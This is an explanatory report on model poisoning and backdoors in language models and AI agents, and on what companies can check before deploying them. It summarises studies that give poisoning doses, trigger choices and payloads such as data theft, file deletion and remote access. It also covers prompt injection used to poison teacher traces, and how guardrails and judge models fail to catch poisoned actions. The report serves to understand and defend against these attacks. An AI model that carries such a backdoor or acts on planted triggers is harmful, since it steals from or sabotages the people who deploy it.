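# Model poisoning and the vetting of AI models before companies deploy them

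## What model poisoning is and what it puts at risk

Model poisoning is deliberate tampering with an AI model's training data or weights to change how the model behaves. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. A crude version of poisoning makes the model worse. The version that worries companies leaves the model as good as before at nearly everything but adds a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain condition is met. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor, the condition that activates it the trigger, and what the model then does the payload.

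Suppose a publisher of cookery books runs an assistant that answers readers' questions, and somebody has tampered with the model behind it so that it answers any question about rhubarb by recommending one brand of custard powder. Rhubarb is the trigger, the recommendation is the payload, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. Readers who ask about bread or plums notice nothing unusual. A trigger need not be a single word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that researchers have also used long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages, so it is safer to think of a trigger as a kind of situation than as a password.

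*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that, in practice, a backdoor's trigger has to be rare in normal use. A backdoor that activated every day would reduce the model's performance and make its users suspicious.

An attacker can poison a model in two ways, by planting examples in its training data (data poisoning) or by changing the stored weights of the finished model (weight poisoning). Terms vary between authors. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" only for attacks that work through control of the model itself, which roughly matches weight poisoning, and "poisoning attacks" for both kinds.

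### How a model is made, and who could tamper with it

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than any staff could read. An outsider can tamper at this stage without any access to the developer by controlling some of the pages that the developer will collect. For instance, some training sets circulate as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. In an experiment that the cloud company DigitalOcean summarises, 250 planted documents among a far larger amount of clean text were enough to put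 a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it, first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of which answer is better. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining data and so easier to check, but they often come from crowds of contributors or public collections, and an attacker needs only a contributor's account to tamper with them. Li and colleagues point out that such tampering is also more precise, because this data teaches a model which instructions to follow and which to refuse.

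The next stage is release. The finished model is one or more files of numbers called weights, and a saved copy is called a checkpoint. The developer can keep the checkpoint on its own servers and sell access to it, or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. From this point, an attacker with write access to the file can alter the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. An employee may already have that access. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that an attacker could also gain it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The risk therefore applies to models that a company builds for itself as well as those it gets from others.

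An attacker does not need to break in to poison a model with open weights. Anyone can download a popular model, change it and publish the result as an improved version. The checkpoint on a user's machine is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub, according to *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study by Zeng, Severi and colleagues. In that study, editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to create a backdoor. How well such edits work depends on the method and the model. When Li and colleagues ran older weight-editing attacks against recent open models, the attacks were much less effective.

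Many companies then fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as their own code or laboratory reports. Whoever supplied the base model or the dataset could have tampered with it, and so could anyone inside the company who can write to either. Attackers can also poison adapters, which are small add-on files that hold only the changes made by fine-tuning. People share adapters freely, so an attacker can publish a poisoned one without access to the victim's training run.

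The last stage is deployment, increasingly as an agent, which is software that carries out a model's output as actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model for its next step. Deployment adds few ways to poison a model but greatly expands what a payload can do. Zeng and colleagues write, "Whoever controls the weights therefore controls the agent."

### Prompt injection and infected files

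Two other attacks often turn up in the same conversations, and the checks that catch them do not catch poisoning.

Prompt injection works through the input. Suppose the cookery assistant can search the web, and a recipe site hides a line of text telling AI assistants to recommend the custard. The assistant reads the page and complies. The reader sees the same recommendation as before, but nobody has changed the weights, and the behaviour ends when the page leaves the conversation. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as a command. The attacker only needs to be able to type to the model or control a document it will read. Checking the weights before deployment cannot find an injection that arrives afterwards, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions in the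 input is unlikely to catch a poisoned model's trigger when it is a word like rhubarb. Such a trigger may also reach an agent inside a web page or a file, just as an injected instruction does.

Some model file formats can carry ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, distinguishes this from poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulation of the data used in pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (the conversion of text into numerical vectors), and mentions malicious code in model files as a further risk of shared repositories. A malware scanner looks for code, and a poisoned model may contain none. Its file holds the same kind of numbers, in the same places, as a clean model's file. A clean scan is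 therefore not evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

### What a company with secrets could lose

Much of the value of a chip designer or drug maker is in its files, such as circuit layouts, process settings, assay results and compounds not yet patented.

A poisoned model could leak a company's secrets. A model by itself produces only text, but an agent that can run commands and reach the network can also send data out. OWASP lists data exfiltration and hidden command execution among the possible results of a backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, discusses how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. What the attacker can then reach depends on the permissions the company gave the agent. A chat model on a sealed network is much safer in this respect,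 though code it writes may later run on a machine with an outside connection. Fine-tuning a model on the secrets creates a different risk, because an attacker can prepare a base model so that models fine-tuned from it reveal more about their training data.

A poisoned model can sabotage a company's work without a network connection. Vassilev and colleagues say poisoned data could make a code assistant suggest insecure code. A poisoned design assistant could likewise introduce a fault into one block of a circuit, or mishandle one class of measurements in an analysis script, and do so only on projects that match the trigger. An engineer who found the fault would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since clean models make mistakes too. In chip and drug development, such faults may not surface until the company has paid for a production run or a trial.

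The third loss is advice biased in someone else's favour. The custard powder example shows the same problem, but the stakes are higher when the advice is about which supplier to choose, which compound to drop or which patent looks weak. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a competitor plants falsified documents in the training data so that the model repeats the falsehoods. Steering may be the hardest of the three to notice, because no files leak, nothing breaks, and each recommendation can be defensible on its own. Only comparing many answers, with and without the favoured party in the question, would reveal the bias.

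How likely these attacks are is mostly a matter of judgement. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, which is mildly reassuring, but the victim of a working backdoor has little to report. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list ranks data and model poisoning fifth among ten risks to applications built on language models, down from fourth, with prompt injection first. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new list, practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the weight in that ranking and recorded incidents one quarter.

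### Three ways to use a model, and what each lets the customer inspect

A company can use a model through a vendor's interface, download its weights, or fine-tune a downloaded model on its own data. This choice determines how much evidence the company can collect about the model.

| Way of using the model | What the customer can examine | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's interface | The model's answers and, with some vendors, the probabilities it gave to each token | The training data, the weights, and whether the model behind the interface is still the one that the customer tested |
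| Downloaded weights | Every weight, the model's internal activity as it runs, and its answers to any number of tests | The training data, and everyone who handled the file before the download |
| Model fine-tuned in-house | All of that, plus the fine-tuning data and the weights before and after | The base model's own training, and the company's staff and systems |

Li and colleagues sort defences by the same kind of access, from full weights down to text alone, and find that detection and repair generally get weaker as access shrinks. A customer who uses a model through a vendor's interface has the least access. However, no stranger on a public hub has handled the file, and the vendor has a reputation to protect and may have a security team. But the customer's questions, including any secrets in them, travel to the vendor's servers.

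That is one reason companies with secrets are drawn to open weights. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) lists the motives as lower cost, data privacy and greater control, and adds that many organisations do not address the risks. A company that uses open weights keeps its data in-house but becomes responsible for vetting the model. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) describes guidance that companies should verify a model's origin before testing it and add their own safety controls.

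The order in that advice makes sense because a customer can learn little from the weights alone. No line in the file states a rule such as "if this word appears, give that answer", and researchers are still working out how to find such rules inside a model. The customer's best tool is to compare the checkpoint with a reference model, a clean copy of what it should be, and getting that copy requires knowing where the checkpoint came from. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, however, the developer's official copy is poisoned too, so the comparison won't reveal it. Open-weight releases also seldom include the training data, so the customer usually can't inspect that either.

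Fine-tuning a model in-house gives a company the fullest view of it, but may not remove a backdoor. Li and colleagues note that later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors that came in through poisoned data, while those written directly into the weights last longer. They also describe an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the base model behaves normally until the customer fine-tunes it, which activates the backdoor whatever data the customer uses. The evidence for this attack is limited, because the tests covered models of up to 3 billion weights and the success rate fell sharply when the customer's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour. In another attack, the trigger is quantization, the compression that lets a large model run on local hardware, so the full-size version passes every test but the compressed one misbehaves. A company should therefore test the exact version it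 will deploy, after the last change to it.

Whichever route a company takes, it cannot see all of the model's history. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that application designers treat a model as an untrusted component and design the surrounding software to limit the harm a malicious output can do.

### What a benchmark score can and cannot reveal

Most buyers choose a model by its benchmark results, the scores it gets on standard sets of questions or tasks. A good score rules out crude poisoning that makes a model worse all round, but it is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

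If a share *p* of inputs contains the trigger, and a benchmark has *n* questions drawn from the same sort of inputs, the chance that at least one question contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a trigger that appears in one input per million and a benchmark of 10,000 questions, that chance is about 1 per cent. Even if a question did contain the trigger, the payload would spoil a single answer and lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to prompt an investigation.

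Suppose instead that testers read all 10,000 answers carefully and find nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of bad answers is below 3 divided by the number of answers, or 0.03 per cent. At a rate just below that, a company whose agents handle 50,000 requests a day would still get nearly 15 bad answers daily, and an attacker seeking one particular design needs only one.

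Both calculations also overstate the tester's chances, because they assume that test inputs resemble the inputs in use. The attacker chooses the trigger and has good reason to pick something that appears in the victim's work but in no public test, such as the name of an internal project. The attacker can also run public benchmarks and hold back a poisoned model until its scores match those of the original. Zeng and colleagues found that one of their edited models scored close to its original on a mathematics benchmark and a set of command-line tasks.

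Asking more questions of the same kind barely helps. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a tester would need about 3 million questions for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it once, and would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers. Such tests have to search for an unknown trigger, and the attacker could have chosen almost any word, date, topic or combination of them.

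## Poisoning through web data: the 250-document experiment

To poison a model during pretraining, an outsider has to get documents into the text that the developer collects from the web. How practical this is depends partly on how many documents the attack needs. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more of it.

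Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed amount of computation. To separate the effect of model size from that of data quantity, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500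 poisoned documents to each of the eight combinations of model size and data quantity, and repeated the training with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The researchers chose a harmless payload, in which the model would produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas a payload such as insecure code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning.

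The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less probable. For a text of *N* tokens, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 10 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A gap above 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

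The backdoor failed in all models trained with 100 poisoned documents but worked in all those trained with 250 or 500, where the gap at the end of training exceeded 200. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, its gap ended near 240, while the gaps for the two largest models reached 400 to 500. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

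### Why a fixed count differs from a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. The table compares this with what an attacker would need under the older assumption of 0.1 per cent, using documents of the same length.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1 per cent | Share of the data that 250 documents make up |
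|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001 per cent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003 per cent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would take 22 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, both models take the same amount, and the attack gets easier as datasets grow because there are more places to plant the documents. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent of the data would be about 6.5 million documents, while 250 documents would make up one token in 26 million. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

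Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why the extra clean text does not dilute the poison. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, which probably helps the attacker because training on that text does little to undo the link directly.

A backdoor needs only a tiny share of the training data because its success depends on the number of poisoned documents, whereas general damage to a model depends on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase in perplexity, which shows how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law, *Cε*ᵃ, so it shrank towards zero as the share did. An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall therefore needs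 to corrupt a substantial share of the data, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing the result.

### Mixing, order and fine-tuning

For a second set of tests, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the payload was a switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent by changing how many poisoned examples went into each batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights) and how often a poisoned batch appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many were packed into one batch, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. At the same learning rate (the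 size of each update), the attack worked equally well whether the poisoning took place a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but the researchers could not find a rule that predicted it. Just after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the payload. Clean training soon stopped this while much of the backdoor remained, which helps an attacker because a tester is then less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

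In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed. They repeated the German test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 80 per cent at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

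The order of the examples mattered more here than in pretraining. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In one series, lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. So the number needed is nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it varies with the payload and training recipe.

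Later work on fine-tuning mostly agrees. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of attacks that extract a company's fine-tuning data, 100 poisoned examples worked about equally well in datasets of 2,500 and 10,000. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), however, adding clean examples to 500 poisoned ones weakened the payload once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the payload held up even among 400,000 clean ones. Dilution can therefore defeat an attack that is only just large enough, but an attacker can overcome it with a modest number of extra poisoned examples.

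### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

Customers use post-trained models, so a backdoor from pretraining matters to them only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues tested this once, by training the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples in which German questions received English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. But the test favoured the defender, because the examples directly countered the payload, and a developer who does not know the payload cannot write such examples.

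The best-known evidence that backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made it write insecure code. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so the backdoor became harder to find. The main limitation, as Zhang and colleagues note, is that the poisoning happened after pretraining and used a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who can only post text on the web could not poison a model this way.

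Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data and then post-trained the models on clean data. Three of their four attacks survived the post-training. These made the models produce gibberish, repeat private text from their prompts, or favour one product over another. The fourth attack, which was meant to switch off a model's refusals, did not survive. None of the four had the model take an action on a computer.

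Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested one that did. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages: training on examples of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, the same backdoor could be used first for theft and later for sabotage.

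Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, with a trigger that a victim's own request would contain, an ordinary kind of file path. With the file path, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, and in 50.9 per cent of single attempts. With the rare string, it did so at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of prompts. The file path is also more worrying for a company with secrets, because the attacker needs no access once the model is deployed, and paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked just as well.

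Post-training did not remove this backdoor, and the first stage generally made it stronger. A pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, so the payload may rarely appear. In one run of the 4-billion-weight model, it appeared on only 1.3 per cent of prompts before post-training, but in every run it appeared on more than 87 per cent afterwards. A developer who tested only the pretrained checkpoint could easily have missed it. Benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3.

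Hu and colleagues got these results with a much higher dose than 250 documents. At 0.1 per cent, they used roughly 500,000 short documents of about 200 tokens each. With 250 documents, the finished agent never produced the command, at any model size or with either trigger. With 2,500, it did so on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The studies differ in other ways, and the low-dose results rest on single runs, but 250 should not be quoted as the number of documents needed to backdoor an agent.

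Studies also disagree on whether larger models are more exposed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose steadily with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for poison that makes a model prefer one company's products. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept under 15 per cent. The results differ possibly because Graf and colleagues used only 40 short examples per experiment, while Hu and colleagues wrote documents on thousands of topics. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion weights, so both are weak evidence about the models that companies buy.

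### Getting documents into a curated dataset

All of these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. Anthropic argues that getting it there has always been the attacker's main difficulty, more than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to fit in more poison.

Attackers can guarantee that poisoned data enters some datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two large image datasets by buying 60 dollars' worth of expired domains. They also showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot used for training. Moderators would usually undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it. At the time, the researchers knew of no real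 attack on such a dataset.

On the wider web, an attacker has to rely on chance. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted as a public comment is to get into training data, using simulated comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. When they inserted their own comments on those pages, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. The combined chance is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated posting could reach that number, and most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the post.

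This probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while each document in the 250-document experiment contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would carry only a small fraction of the poison. Some sites also block automated posts, which the simulation did not test. When Graf and colleagues had the text rewritten, as some developers do to improve their data, the gibberish attack lost its effect. About two-thirds of the false claims about companies survived, however, so poison that reads like an ordinary opinion is harder to remove than gibberish.

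### What developers can do, and what customers can check

A developer can start by favouring publishers it trusts, giving anonymous text less weight and stripping out comments before training. For datasets that circulate as lists of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, so that anyone who downloads a changed file can tell. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. A hash only shows that a file is the one the curator saw, so it does not help if the file was poisoned from the start. For sites such as Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying pages in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

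Filtering is less reliable because an attack needs so few documents. If it needs 250 and a filter removes a share *r* of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to supply 250/(1 − *r*). A filter that catches 90 per cent raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99 per cent raises it to 25,000. Both are well short of the 155,000 that the largest model would require without a filter if poisoning took a fixed percentage of the training data. Existing quality filters are also not designed to catch poison. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the filters discarded most pages with comments, whether or not the comment was malicious. Hu and colleagues report that their most effective documents stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

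Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, did not affect whether poison survived in the simulation, and an attacker can evade it by varying the text. Records of where each document came from do not block poison either, but a developer who later finds a backdoor can use them to trace its source and leave that source out of the next model's training data. Because no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

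A customer can do very little of this, and even published training data would be hard to inspect. If the 13-billion-weight model's data came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 260 million of them. A reviewer would have to read about 720,000 at random for a 50% chance of encountering one of the 250 poisoned ones. Searching by computer is faster, but the customer would need to know what to search for. The customer could more realistically ask for evidence about the developer's process, such as which sources it used and how many deliberately planted, harmless test documents got past its filters.

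## Poisoned training data for AI agents: the Malice in Agentland study

Developers train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw, such as a web page or a tool's result, and what it did next. Paying people to record traces is expensive, so developers increasingly have a powerful model (the teacher) carry out tasks and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on its traces. The teacher often uses live websites and tools that other people run. Whoever controls one of those pages or tools can influence what the teacher does, and therefore what the student learns, without access to the dataset.

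In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this method of attack alongside two older ones: contributing poisoned traces to a dataset and publishing a poisoned base model for others to fine-tune. Most of the researchers worked at ServiceNow, a software company that sells AI agents.

### The tasks and the results

The researchers used two standard sets of agent tasks. In τ-Bench, the agent helps a simulated customer of a shop or an airline by calling tools, such as those that look up an account or change an order. In WebArena, it carries out tasks in a web browser. The student models were mostly small open-weight models. Customer service tasks used Qwen-2.5 with 3 or 7 billion weights, and web tasks used Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion or Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The payload was always data theft, in which an agent that met the trigger sent the customer's details or the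 user's goal to the attacker's server. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent did so.

| Way in | Tasks | Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success rate | Success at ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Customer service | 2.5 per cent (100 traces) | 97 per cent | Close to a cleanly fine-tuned model |
| Poisoned dataset | Web | 1 per cent (454 single steps) | 99 per cent | Close to a cleanly fine-tuned model |
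| Manipulated environment | Customer service | 5 per cent (200 traces) | 100 per cent | 44 per cent, against 23 before fine-tuning |
| Manipulated environment | Web | 2.3 per cent (1,242 single steps) | 92 per cent | 16 per cent, against 0.6 before fine-tuning |
| Poisoned base model | Customer service | 50 per cent, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90 per cent | Rose at first during clean fine-tuning |
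| Poisoned base model | Web | 25 per cent, then clean fine-tuning | 100 per cent | Rose at first during clean fine-tuning |

### A dataset with poisoned traces

The customer-service dataset contained 4,000 clean traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect, and adding 80 produced the payload in about 1 per cent of tasks, but adding 100 produced it in 97 per cent. Removing some of the poison may therefore stop the attack completely or barely affect it, depending on how much is left. On the web tasks, 225 poisoned steps among 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect. Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed within each set of tasks, so their results do not show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more.

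Larger models were no safer. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded in 47 per cent of customer-service tasks on the model with 3 billion weights, and in more than 99 per cent on the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights.

In the web tasks, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked in 98 per cent of tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8 per cent. Raising the poisoned share to 25 per cent lifted the random string to 59 per cent, but ordinary task success fell from 21.6 to 11.4 per cent, which a developer might notice. The triggers that work best also look the least suspicious, so they are hard to catch by reading through the training data.

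### A manipulated environment

To plant a backdoor without access to the dataset, the researchers used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a tool's output or a web page that the teacher model would read. Whenever the teacher followed them, its trace presented the theft as the correct action at that point. For the web tasks, other models then assigned each trace a goal and scored its quality, and the researchers kept only traces with high scores. Many poisoned traces passed both checks.

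The trigger in this test was the injected text itself, which could work as an ordinary prompt injection on an unpoisoned model. Boisvert and colleagues therefore tried the same text on the student before fine-tuning. It worked in 17 per cent of customer-service tasks and 41 per cent of web tasks. Fine-tuning raised those rates to 100 and 92 per cent. The attacker still has to get the text in front of the deployed agent, where a filter that recognises injected instructions may catch it.

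The gains in ordinary task success look dramatic because the baseline is a model with no fine-tuning. They mostly show that fine-tuning helps even when some of the data is poisoned. But a buyer would see the same gains and could reasonably take them as a reason to adopt the model.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a related risk for coding agents that work through benchmark tasks and then rewrite their own tools. When the tasks were poisoned and the step in which the agent diagnoses its weaknesses was modified, agents based on two different models built tools that didn't verify a server's identity. The attack did not always work, since one model proposed a safe version of the tool in a test of another kind of flaw.

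### Clean fine-tuning of a poisoned base model

To test the third route of attack, Boisvert and colleagues further fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data. The customer-service models got 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which only 70 came from the airline tasks used in the test. The web models got a clean version of the poisoned data, which most customers would not have. The backdoor survived in both settings.

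This seems to contradict two earlier findings. Li and colleagues noted that fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors introduced through poisoned data, and Souly and colleagues almost removed one with 100,000 clean examples. The amounts of poisoned and clean data probably explain much of the difference. Boisvert and colleagues used far more poison than the attack needed, and their customer-service models saw at most 5,000 clean examples. A backdoor planted with 100 traces might well be weaker. But someone who publishes a poisoned base model controls all the data they fine-tune it on and can use as much poison as they like. The heavily poisoned version is therefore the more realistic test for a company that downloads base models.

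### How the defences fared

The researchers first screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content. On the directly poisoned datasets, each model flagged less than 8 per cent of the poisoned examples. The model with the highest detection rate also flagged 52 per cent of the clean customer-service data, because those conversations contain many addresses and card details.

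Screening worked better against the manipulated environment in one case. The guardrail AprielGuard flagged 69 per cent of the poisoned web steps with no false positives, but it flagged under 10 per cent of the poisoned customer-service traces. More than 370 poisoned web steps would still remain, above the 225 at which direct poisoning began to have an effect. Two of the other guardrails caught nothing. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions may have influenced the guardrails too.

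The researchers tried a defence called Watch the Weights on the poisoned base models. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flags any input that activates those directions unusually strongly. It caught every triggered input, but it also flagged 97 per cent of clean customer-service tasks and all the clean web tasks, too many for its flags to be useful. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the data they used to define normal behaviour, which did not match the test tasks closely enough. A company with good records of its own agent's normal work might get better results, but the researchers did not test this.

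Having another model judge the agent's actions as it worked gave the most uneven results. On the web tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false positives. On customer service, it caught none and flagged 89 per cent of clean cases. The smaller GPT-5 nano caught 88 per cent of malicious actions in customer service, but with a false-positive rate of 59 per cent. At those rates, if one task in a thousand contained the trigger, there would be nearly 700 false alarms for every real one. Sending data to an outside service can be a normal part of the job, so a judge needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions to identify whether a particular call is theft.

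### Poisoned coding agents

*Malice in Agentland* used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks. Boisvert and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning would remove a backdoor, but they expected that it would not, because a poisoned agent that completes its task still earns the reward.

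Later work on coding agents supports these findings. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured such an attack in *Kerkoporta*. They poisoned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, using traces of coding tasks. Their payloads deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands the user typed, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The study shares three authors with *Trained to betray*, the November 2026 report by Minnich and colleagues on poisoned datasets and checkpoints.

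The attack needed a lot of poisoned data to work outside familiar tasks. The researchers added poisoned traces to about 2,400 clean ones. When the number of poisoned traces was 10 per cent of the number of clean ones or less, the payload sometimes ran on tasks like those in the training data, but never in code repositories that the model had not seen in training. At 25 per cent, the average success rate in unfamiliar repositories was between 33 and 63 per cent, depending on the model and payload, and at 50 per cent it was between 84 and 95 per cent. *Malice in Agentland* reported high success rates with much less poison, but its direct-poisoning tests used the same kinds of tasks as the training data. Someone who contributes a few traces to a shared dataset may therefore get a backdoor that works only in familiar settings, while an attacker who fine-tunes and publishes a whole checkpoint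 can choose how much poison to use.

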